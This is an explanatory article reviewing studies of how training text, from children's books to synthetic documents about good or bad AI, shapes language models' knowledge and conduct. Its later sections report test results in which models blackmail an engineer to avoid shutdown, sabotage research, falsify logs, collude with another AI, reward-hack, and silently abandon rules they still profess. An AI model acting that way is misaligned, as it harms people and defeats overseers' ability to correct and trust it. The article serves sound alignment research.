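| Easy web pages | 0.150 | 0.390 | 0.200 | 0.243 |
| Ordinary web pages | 0.137 | 0.457 | 0.182 | 0.229 |

Books for the youngest children gave the best result on three of the four tests. The exception was ConceptNet, whose sentences Romero and Razniewski consider too unnatural to be a good test. Easy web pages did much worse, so short words and sentences are not enough to explain the result. Books for older children also helped on the same three tests, although they state obvious facts no more often than web pages do. Something else about these books must have contributed, possibly the stories, the careful editing or the choice of subjects.

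The books also contained far less text than C4, only two megabytes, and a model that trains on less new text may forget less of what it already knew. That could explain why training BERT on the books worked better than training it on web pages, but not why it worked better than no further training. The books were also of different kinds, and nobody compared the stories with the picture books that simply explain what animals eat.

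The model's answers show both the benefit and a risk of training on books for small children, which contain a lot of common sense about the world but also many talking animals. Before the extra training, BERT's top completions for "Bears [blank]" included "Club", "vs" and "Town", presumably because of sports teams. Afterwards they included "bite", "eat", "walk" and "sleep", but also "sing", "dance" and "kiss".

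The benefit of training on children's books nearly vanished when Romero and Razniewski also trained the model directly on common-sense statements. Among the predictions they showed to people, the version that had first trained on children's books did better than the version that had not in 13 percent of cases, worse in 10 percent, and equally well in 77 percent.

Simple stories are also poor training data on their own. *What Should Baby Models Read?* (2024) found that small models trained on TinyStories did badly on both EWoK (world knowledge) and BLiMP (grammar). It recommends the richer stories in Project Gutenberg's books instead. This is compatible with the BERT finding, because BERT had already been trained on Wikipedia and thousands of novels before it was trained on picture books. Children's books may add knowledge that a model lacks without being enough to train it on their own.

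### Knowing what somebody else believes

Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. For example, John puts a shovel in a toolbox and leaves, and someone else moves the shovel to a van. A child who understands that John didn't see the move will say that he will look in the toolbox. The task is a very short story, and novels often contain longer ones in which a character acts on a belief that the reader knows is false. A model might learn this kind of reasoning from fiction.

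Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, studied when it appears during training. They used 192 passages in which one character either sees or misses the move, and compared the probabilities that a model gives to the two places:

log₂ (p(first place) / p(second place)).

A positive value is correct if the character didn't see the move, and a negative value is correct if the character did. Some passages ended by mentioning a belief directly, as in "Dave thinks the book is in the", and others only implied the belief, as in "Dave looks for the book in the".

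The researchers tested saved copies of Pythia and Olmo 2 models from different points in their training. The Pythia models, which trained on about a tenth as much text as the Olmo 2 models, did no better than guessing at any size, and neither did the smallest Olmo 2 model. Only the Olmo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in pretraining. Improvement seems to require both a large model and a large amount of text.

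Even these two models passed the false-belief passages only when the last sentence contained a word like "thinks". When it said only where the character looked, they picked the object's real location more than half the time. "Thinks" also made the 13-billion-parameter model more likely to pick the object's original location when the character had seen it moved. This suggests that the model had partly learned a shortcut, since people tend to write "he thinks" when he is wrong. Post-training improved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers to the harder false-belief passages, which only imply a belief.

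The models generally learned to identify where the shovel was, or who had moved it, earlier and more accurately than where somebody would look for it. But they did not cleanly separate facts from beliefs. When Rivière and colleagues asked the 13-billion-parameter model about the person who moved the object, its answer depended on what the other character had seen, even though the person who moves the object always knows where it is.

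These results don't show which text was responsible, because the researchers used existing models and did not vary the amount of fiction in their training. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, which includes a large collection of books, so including novels is evidently not enough. It is impossible to tell whether the novels contributed anything, because the models were trained on so little text overall and there was no comparison model trained without the novels.

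Results from Roland and So on characters' intentions and from Liu and colleagues on story endings give indirect reasons to expect that stories help models reason about beliefs. The work on arithmetic gives another reason. If models learn to calculate from examples of people calculating, they may learn to reason about beliefs from examples of people reasoning about them. Detective novels contain many such examples, but so do court reports, gossip, advice columns and psychology textbooks, some of which describe the false-belief task itself.

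An experiment could separate these possibilities by training otherwise identical models on novels, on true accounts of people misleading and misunderstanding one another, and on expository text about the mind. The tests would need new passages that never use the word "thinks" and matching passages in which nobody is mistaken. Otherwise a model that had only learned that novelists often write about mistaken people would seem to understand them.

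## Does text about AI change how an AI behaves?

Text about AI can strongly affect how a small model answers multiple-choice questions about what an AI should do. Its effect on how larger models behave in conversations and practical tasks is much less certain. In the main experiment, adding documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training data cut its misalignment rate from 45 to 9 percent. OpenAI then trained a larger model on the same kind of documents, taught it to reason, and found no consistent effect except on questions close to the documents' subject matter.

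### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that training a model to predict blog posts about powerful AI with bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals itself. Under this hypothesis, called self-fulfilling misalignment, models behave badly partly because their training text describes AI behaving badly.

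The proposed mechanism is a kind of role-play. If a text says the speaker is an AI, the model draws on what it has learned about how AIs talk and act. It learned this partly from stories about HAL and the Terminator, research papers about deceptive models, and forum arguments about human extinction.

A model can also learn behaviour from plain statements. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model trained on lines such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When the prompt identified the model as Latent's AI, it answered in German. To do so, it had to combine the two statements and apply them to itself.

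Something similar seems to have happened in a commercial model. Anthropic reported that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because the training data included published, non-fiction transcripts of that research. Anthropic has since also blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil for Claude Opus 4's attempts at blackmail in tests, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

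Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical". Many kinds of misbehaviour in current models closely match what safety writers had predicted, but this could also be because the writers were simply right, or because researchers look mainly for the behaviour they expect.

Some critics think the stories don't matter, because a capable AI could arrive at self-preservation without reading about HAL. An AI with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches it off. When commenters on Turner's post raised this, he replied that he was concerned with tendencies, not knowledge. Text saying that AI deceives might make a model more inclined to deceive, regardless of what it could work out for itself. Both views could be correct, but the experiments so far can only test Turner's, because they change what a model reads and do not show what a far more capable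 system would work out alone.

### Four models that read different things about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test that started from pretraining. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on 50 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in what their training text said about AI.

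The first model trained on the unfiltered web text. For the second, the team filtered out text about AI by discarding any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that mentioned something like a robot together with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the midtraining data, and the team filled the gap by repeating some of the remaining documents.

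The third and fourth models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of their training tokens. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes decision. It takes the harmful or disloyal action in one set and the good action in the other. The documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions, based on texts about AI safety. In one question, an AI has to design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to follow the developers. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad action.

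Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts. For each one, the team generated roughly 2,800 good-AI and 2,800 bad-AI documents. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether a model learned anything beyond the situations in its training data.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misalignment rate, questions with matching documents | Misalignment rate, questions without |
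|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered web text | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad-AI documents | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus good-AI documents | 9% | 6% |

Adding good-AI documents had by far the largest effect, and that effect was almost as large on the textbook questions. Filtering also helped. Adding bad-AI documents, the most direct test of the hypothesis, raised the rate by only six points on the matching questions and made no difference on the others.

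A model that guesses at random would score 50 percent on this test, so the unfiltered model's 45 percent and the 51 percent after training on bad-AI documents are both closer to chance than to a preference for harm. Small models often choose whichever option comes first, so the team asked every question in both orders. A model that always chose the first option would then score exactly 50 percent, regardless of its training data about AI. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, which may have pushed its score up towards 50 and exaggerated the benefit of filtering.

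Timing made a large difference. Tice and colleagues also trained models that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining (about 500 million tokens) or only in a short extra stage at the end. Bad-AI documents raised the misalignment rate to 67 percent when added in midtraining and to 74 percent when added at the end. On the textbook questions, the rates were 60 and 68 percent. These models did prefer the bad action, and they are better evidence for the hypothesis than the model trained on eleven times as many such documents throughout training.

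Tice and colleagues have no explanation for that model's low score. Its misalignment rate fell sharply early in midtraining, although the proportion of bad-AI documents in its training data had not changed. Each training run took about 20,000 GPU hours, so they could not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

### Why this is not a test of science fiction

The synthetic documents were a mixture of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries, although news coverage of the hypothesis tends to focus on science fiction. Tice and colleagues did not train a separate model on each format, so developers can't tell from the result whether the fiction contributed. The fall from 45 to 9 percent could have come mostly from the papers and news articles.

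The filter also failed to isolate fiction. It removed stories about evil robots, but technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" triggered it most often. It also caught a news report about military ethics that mentioned a robot for finding land mines, and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on networking. The team had set the filter to catch everything relevant, so it also caught many irrelevant documents.

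They also tested two collections made up only of fiction, and both did much worse than the mixed documents when added during midtraining. One consisted of 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being whose name was an invented token. When the prompt identified the model trained on these new stories as that being, its misalignment rate was lower than the unfiltered model's. However, its web training text had also been filtered, which may explain part of the difference.

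This comparison doesn't show that stories are a poor way to teach good conduct, because the team wrote the mixed documents around the situations in the test, whereas Huck's companion never has to decide whether to deceive its developers. In many of the stories, the good character was minor and most of the text was plot and scenery. A fair comparison would describe the same AI in the same dilemma, once as a story and once as a report.

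### What remained after post-training

People rarely use base models, so Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, based on the public recipe for Olmo 3 but without its reinforcement learning. They then asked the questions again, both without a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) and with one describing the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". The table shows misalignment rates on the questions with matching documents.

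| Training data | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad-AI documents in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Bad-AI documents at the end only | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Good-AI documents throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good-AI documents in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
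| Good-AI documents at the end only | 1% | 15% | 9% |

The benefit of the good-AI documents shrank but clearly remained. The benefit of filtering fell from 14 points to four without the system prompt. The model trained on bad-AI documents throughout behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. But models that were given the bad-AI documents late in training were still about ten points worse than the unfiltered model.

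Ordinary training can also produce low scores on this test. Olmo 2 7B, a model of similar size with no such documents added, had a misalignment rate of 17 percent without the system prompt and 8 percent with it. It had much more training overall, so the comparison is rough. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their post-training data dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking. The good-AI documents may have made up for this omission, which better post-training could also have corrected.

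The improvement lasted through another 730 million tokens of training on Python code and multiple-choice questions, with misalignment rates staying close to their levels at the end of post-training. But the good-AI documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. When the team fine-tuned the four models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

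The models trained on good-AI documents did modestly worse on tests of ability. Across seven standard benchmarks, the average score was 49 percent for the unfiltered model, 45 percent for the model given good-AI documents throughout training, and 47 percent for the model given them late. Scores dropped by 11 points on each of two tests, one of elementary science and one of practical common sense. Each model was trained only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

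### OpenAI's experiment with a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether the effect would appear in a model closer to a commercial system. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good-AI documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of bad-AI documents. The third did not get this training step.

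All three versions then received the same reasoning training, first on examples and later by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other problems whose answers software can check. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or magnified the effect of the documents. The three versions ended up about equally capable.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the version trained on good-AI documents did best and the version trained on bad-AI documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three versions picked the good action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had, which left less room for improvement.

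OpenAI next ran seven tests in which the model had to write a reply. They included a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone who plans to replace it, and conversations adapted from real ChatGPT use in which earlier models had tended to deceive the user. On five of them, it made little difference whether the documents had described good or bad AI. The version trained on good-AI documents behaved better in the blackmail scenario, while the version trained on bad-AI documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

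Both versions did at least as well on all seven tests as the third version, which had no added documents. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI misconduct of any kind may help the model recognise situations in which an AI could do wrong. The experiment can't confirm this, because no version was trained on extra text about something else. A fourth version, trained on 340 million tokens about gardening or tax law, would have shown whether the subject of the documents mattered.

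In the last set of tests, the model acted as an agent. Some tests gave it a chance to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose. Others set programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The version trained on good-AI documents did best on two tests, one on colluding with another AI and one on falsifying logs, and worst on one about checking long documents. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly.

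### Why did the effect fade?

OpenAI says one possible reason is that 340 million tokens was too little text. But Tice and colleagues got some of their largest effects from about 500 million tokens. The effect may depend on the amount of text relative to the rest of a model's training, and OpenAI doesn't say how much text its model had already been trained on.

A later paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), varied the amount of text directly and found that more text did not make the effect robust. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. In one set of documents the clerks follow a charter that shares work out fairly, and in the other they choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models with 12 to 110 billion parameters on up to a billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which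 the fair crew was also the cheapest.

The documents determined how the largest model interpreted these ambiguous examples. After 190 million tokens of midtraining that included documents about the charter, the model chose the fair crew 90 percent of the time when it was not also the cheapest. Changing 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, so that the clerk chose a cheap crew over the fair one reduced that rate to 13 percent. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so talking to it would not have revealed the change.

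Because the setting is invented, this isn't a replication of either earlier experiment. But it suggests why results from a clean laboratory pipeline might not carry over to a commercial one, where millions of later examples are unlikely to all be consistent with the documents.

The type of later training seems to matter too. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned a 26-billion-parameter model on ambiguous examples, the charter documents raised its rate of fair choices by 34 points compared with a control. When they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only eight points. Models that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. OpenAI's model had also been through reinforcement learning, and on the tests furthest from the documents, further reinforcement learning changed its behaviour more than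 the documents did.

Timing explains less. OpenAI suggests that documents might have a more lasting effect if they came earlier in training. In Tice and colleagues' results, the good-AI documents did work best after post-training when they had been included throughout, but adding them only at the end gave results within two points of that.

The form of the test is probably a large part of the explanation. All the main results from Tice and colleagues come from multiple-choice questions with two options. The right answer is also obvious to a strong model. GPT-5.2 picked the bad action less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful and harmless, and 99 percent of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. A small model could learn from the documents that an AI in this kind of question picks the cooperative option, without learning anything that affects how it writes code.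 OpenAI found an effect on those same questions, even after reinforcement learning, but not on different tests.

Salience could explain why documents about bad AI sometimes helped, as with the model that was trained on them throughout and was better after post-training than the unfiltered model. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the same documents did lasting harm when Tice and colleagues added them late in training.

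### Can text about bad AI be useful?

A model might also learn from a document about misconduct when to expect such misconduct. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the same researchers, deliberately used this. The researchers invented a word for a special "quarantine" mode and wrote documents in which AIs behave badly in that mode, for research purposes, and well everywhere else. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text.

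The team then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt saying that it was in quarantine mode. Tested without that prompt, the model gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that had the same fine-tuning and prompts but had not been trained on the documents. On a broader set of misalignment tests, the rates were 17 and 41 percent.

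Training on hundreds of millions of tokens about AI misconduct therefore made this model safer, because the text also gave a reason for the misconduct and a limit to it. The method did not work reliably on models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that merely resembled the quarantine prompt brought back some of the bad behaviour. Telling the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice is simpler, needs no special documents, and prevented more of the risky advice.

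### A more encouraging result in a large model

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) reports some success in realistic tests. Researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented forum threads, blog posts, emails and research papers describing a world in which Gemini has certain good traits, and on example conversations that showed those traits. The tests included a therapy session with a deluded client, played by another model, and office tasks in which Gemini itself might be replaced.

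The example conversations on their own improved behaviour on every test. The documents improved it on most tests, and often added to the benefit of the conversations. The documents worked only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation, much as Baines and colleagues' model kept praising a charter it no longer followed.

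Several differences could explain why Google DeepMind found an effect and OpenAI did not. Google DeepMind's documents described Gemini by name, whereas Tice and colleagues' documents were about various fictional AIs. Google DeepMind's documents also explained why Gemini acted as it did, and the example conversations taught the same traits. OpenAI followed its documents with training on mathematics and code, which gave the model little opportunity to apply what the documents taught. The Google DeepMind team did not test these differences separately, so any of them could be responsible.

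Many of the researchers' early documents had a character who criticises Gemini and then realises that it was right. The researchers suspect that this plot muddled the lesson for the model trained on the documents, so they told the model that wrote them to avoid such plots.

### Filtering and its limits

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering out text about bad AI added little once the training data included the documents about good AI. Before post-training, filtering lowered the misalignment rate from 9 to 4 percent. After post-training, the filtered model did two points better with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt and two points worse without any system prompt. To get this small and inconsistent gain, a developer would have to remove almost a tenth of the training data, including much of the information a model needs to answer questions about AI or help with safety research.

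The case for removing specific technical material is stronger. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that a model that has never read about security measures would have to work out how to get around them, and would be more likely to make a mistake and be caught. This argument concerns what a model knows about its overseers, so it doesn't depend on self-fulfilling misalignment. A research paper is far more likely than a novel to reveal such information.

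Developers could also keep the text and label it, so that a model learns to treat stories of harmful AI as examples of what not to do. Turner does not want people to stop writing about the dangers of AI. In an addition to his post, he asked developers to change how they train models and to leave human conversations alone. He noted that a few people censoring themselves would hardly matter among trillions of tokens. One commenter added that developers can only know to filter such text if someone has already written about the risk.

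Adding good-AI documents may have its own drawback. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum post, argues that capable models may recognise the documents as fabricated, since nothing else in the training data refers to them, and come to distrust the people who made them. A reply to the post cites a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well this kind of training worked. The reply also proposes telling the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. None of the experiments above tested for distrust, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models were probably too weak to show it.

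## Can stories written for training improve a model's conduct?

Anthropic has trained versions of Claude on fictional stories about a well-behaved AI, which made the models less likely to blackmail people or sabotage research in tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the stories helped both on their own and when added to other documents. But a small set of ordinary conversations without stories brought misconduct close to zero. A separate project wrote far more fiction for a much smaller model and had little success.

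### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In a 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 had access to an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an engineer planned to shut the model down at 5pm that day and was having an affair. Felton (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Thinks Their Chatbot Chooses Evil* that the model threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer cancelled the shutdown. Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 percent of trials. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real situations usually offer more options.

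Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause of the blackmail was a gap in Claude's safety training, rather than rewards that accidentally encouraged it or bad habits picked up while learning other tasks. The safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools, so it could talk but could not send an email or delete a file. In an unfamiliar dilemma where it could act, the model fell back on its behavioural prior, the way it tends to act without specific training for the situation. The researchers think it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story might.

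Two observations support this explanation. When the company ran a scaled-down version of its safety training on a smaller model, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off, as expected if the training was incomplete but not harmful. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to that kind of training, models improved faster on the blackmail test and similar tests. The tools were of no use for the requests in the training data, so their presence seems to have helped simply by making the training more like the situations in which the model misbehaved.

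The researchers also changed the AI's name in a scenario that tempts the model to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave it a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Safety training had apparently tied good conduct partly to the character called Claude, and the model drew on other characters when it had a different name. The name is only part of the explanation, because the model still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

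The name test does not show where the other characters came from. Kutasov and colleagues say that the model most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, but they did not trace the behaviour to any documents or train a model without science fiction. Grosse and colleagues used influence functions on similar answers and found articles about AI risk and a story about a man dying of thirst, as well as text about HAL. Better stories could improve a model's behaviour even if bad stories did not cause the problem.

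### How Anthropic made the stories

For the first batch of stories, the researchers gave a base model Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. They then added a note that Claude had studied the constitution and written stories about superintelligent AI, one of which was printed below. The prompt ended with a title, and the base model continued it by writing the story.

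The stories were clearly fictional and did not focus on blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. This matters because a model trained on stories about refusing blackmail might learn only to refuse blackmail. Anthropic had also pretrained the models before it published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have recognised it from their pretraining data.

A later batch contained about 12,000 stories, or roughly 30 million tokens. Many are about ordinary but difficult conversations with users, in which the AI sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays composed when things go badly. The narrator describes how the AI experiences the situation, often through an inner monologue, and explains its decisions.

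Kutasov and colleagues call these qualities good "mental health". They reason that a model's idea of any character depends heavily on what it has learned about people. If a calm and secure person is less likely to lash out under threat, a model that has learned to play a calm and secure AI might be too. Fiction suits this purpose because a narrator can describe thoughts that the character never says aloud. An example conversation contains only what the user and the assistant write to each other, unless the developer also includes the assistant's private reasoning.

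### How much did the stories help?

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories, then on a general set of conversations that taught it to answer as an assistant. It did better than a model trained only on the conversations when tested on "honeypots", scenarios that give an AI a goal and an unethical way of achieving it. The unethical acts included blackmail, research sabotage and framing a colleague for a crime. Felton reports that the rate of sabotaging cancer research fell from over 65 percent to about 45 percent.

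The researchers then added the 12,000 later stories to a larger collection of documents about Claude and its constitution. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and other honeypot misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with using the same documents alone. A model that had misbehaved 30 percent of the time would instead misbehave between 10 and 23 percent of the time.

The most widely applicable result comes from training on documents and stories together. A large collection that emphasized positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Another mixture, with more than 300 million tokens and some stories, reduced it from over 60 to 25 percent. The rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. Some of the benefit of adding stories may therefore come from adding more relevant text of any kind, although 30 million tokens is a small addition to a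 collection of that size.

These experiments also lacked a comparison with stories about something else. The first baseline model skipped the document training, so it was trained on less text and had no text about AI ethics just before its assistant training. This omission is serious because, on OpenAI's version of the blackmail test, even training on documents about bad AI led to substantially better behaviour than training on no documents. Stories in which the AI behaves badly might have given Anthropic part of the same improvement.

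Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which feature of the stories matters. They think the emphasis on psychological health was important, but say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well. They did not report a test that separates these two explanations, such as comparing stories about a calm AI with stories about an equally ethical AI that is anxious and harsh on itself.

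### Why examples of good behaviour were not enough

The best-performing training data in the study contained no stories. Before trying fiction, the team generated tens of thousands of scenarios like the honeypots and trained Claude on about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted the temptation to misbehave. The table shows how Claude Sonnet 4 did on the three honeypots after training on these and other conversations.

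| Training conversations | Tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists and reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation therefore made only a modest difference. To get better responses to train on, the researchers added an instruction when generating them. The most effective instruction was to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception, object to unjust rules through legitimate means and leave final decisions to people. The researchers removed the instruction before training, so the model had to learn to respond this way without it.

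Two of the published examples show the difference. In the one written without the extra instruction, an AI that assesses damaged ships has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It refuses, but mostly discusses ship safety and its own goals. In the one written with the instruction, another AI has a chance to falsify its performance data. It considers its duty not to deceive anyone, points out that the comparison with its rival is unfair, and decides to complain through the proper channels. A model could learn from the first response that sabotage is a poor way to keep ships safe, while the second offers a reason to refuse that applies even when sabotage would work.

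That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the reasoning. The instruction also made the AI more willing to defer to people, and the first response does mention integrity. A stricter test would keep each decision the same and vary only the explanation. The team did cut every dataset to 8,000 conversations to check whether the number of examples was responsible, and got similar results.

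In the "difficult advice" conversations, the user faces the dilemma. One user is a security architect for a power grid who wants to let automated defences act without human approval more often, because attackers are exploiting the delay that approval causes. Claude declines to name a new limit. It asks what went wrong when an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, suggests automating only small, reversible actions, and says the grid's operators and leadership should take part in the decision.

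Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of an AI resisting temptation, even though the AI giving advice never has to choose between its own survival and someone's privacy. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As a last step in producing the data, Claude rewrote each response to follow the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent, almost as high as with no training at all.

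Training directly on copies of a test also makes the test uninformative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike its training data it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such honeypots. The model trained on advice also did better than the honeypot-trained models on a broader automated assessment of misconduct.

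The same drawback affects one of the company's headline results. In its shorter summary, also called *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic says that every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 had trained on artificial honeypots too, so its score is weak evidence about its wider conduct. The scores of later models are better evidence, but they don't show what the stories contributed, because those models also benefited from new advice data, constitution documents and reinforcement learning.

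The figures above also can't show that advice works better than stories. The advice experiments started with Claude Sonnet 4, a finished assistant, and averaged results across three honeypots. The drop from 65 to 19 percent was in blackmail alone, in models trained from a base model on documents and then on a general set of conversations. Those models had much less safety training than Sonnet 4 and more room to improve. To compare advice with stories, Anthropic would have to train the same base model on equal amounts of each.

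### Why use documents at all?

Training on conversations works well, but Kutasov and colleagues think documents are still useful because they can give a model knowledge about its own character, which conversations can then build on.

One experiment trained separate models on documents about Claude and on the same documents converted into conversations. For each conversation, Claude wrote a question that a user might ask, and the answer was a lightly rephrased version of the document. The models trained on documents were better at recalling Claude's constitution and less likely to make things up about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

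The researchers suggest that this has to do with the stage of training at which each kind of text usually appears. A model learns facts from documents in pretraining, then learns from conversations in post-training how to use what it has learned. If a new fact first appears in an assistant's answer, the model might learn the fact, or it might learn that the assistant makes things up when a user asks about that subject. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

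Most of the documents in the collection were not stories. Anthropic had Claude list about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divide them into thousands of subtypes, including a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Claude then wrote the documents, a fresh copy of the model revised them, and a final filter removed any that contradicted the constitution. Some documents were neutral about the constitution or critical of it. The best documents either looked like ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution.

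There is some evidence that the models learned more than how to recite the constitution. Models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. But many of these models differed in how much text they were trained on, and more text could have improved recall and conduct separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues found this difference even in Claude Opus 4.5, and take it as a sign that the model does not fully identify with Claude.

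### What happened during reinforcement learning

An improvement is of little use if later training removes it, so the team prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had trained only on general conversations, and the other three had first trained on constitution documents. Two of those three then trained on better conversations, either about avoiding harm or about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour.

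The versions that started out better stayed better, both at avoiding misconduct and at doing good. Reinforcement learning improved the models further, so the document training seems to have complemented it. This experiment tested constitution documents, sometimes with added conversations. Kutasov and colleagues do not report a separate run for the stories, so we can only infer that the stories' effect would also persist.

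The test was also favourable, because the reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of conduct the documents described. The researchers don't claim that their method would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Its researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or some 200 million tokens, saying that "reward hacking", or cheating to earn a reward, is compatible with good values because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped that a model that later learned to cheat would not become misaligned in other ways, but the documents failed to prevent that wider misalignment.

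### Model Spec Midtraining and missing examples

Other researchers have studied more generally how documents change what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) introduced Model Spec Midtraining, in which a base model trains first on synthetic documents about its model spec, the developer's written account of how the model should behave, and then on example conversations. Google DeepMind closely followed this method in its work on Gemini. It says Li and colleagues showed that the documents can influence how a model generalises from the conversations, and that teaching the reasons for a behaviour can help.

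The method addresses an ambiguity in all training by example. An assistant that refuses to forward a colleague's private messages could be protecting privacy, following an office rule, or avoiding an unfamiliar command. A model trained only on the refusal could learn any of these reasons, and each would lead it to act differently in other situations. Adding a document about the value of privacy to the training data makes it more likely to learn the first.

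Baines and colleagues reproduced some of this in their invented world of AI clerks who assign crews to ships. They also tested whether a model would follow rules that were described in its training documents but never demonstrated. The documents covered all seven clauses of the clerks' charter, while the later examples demonstrated only five. Training on the documents raised the success rate on the other two clauses from 19 to 53 percent in their largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in a 27-billion-parameter model. Both models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

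Many of the charter documents contained worked examples of clerks applying the rules. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples for the two clauses with the same amount of general description, the benefit shrank in both models. The benefit was weaker still in a second setting, an invented programming language called Python 4. There, the team trained models on text about eight unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, and then trained them to follow four of the rules. During this second stage, the models became less likely to follow the other four.

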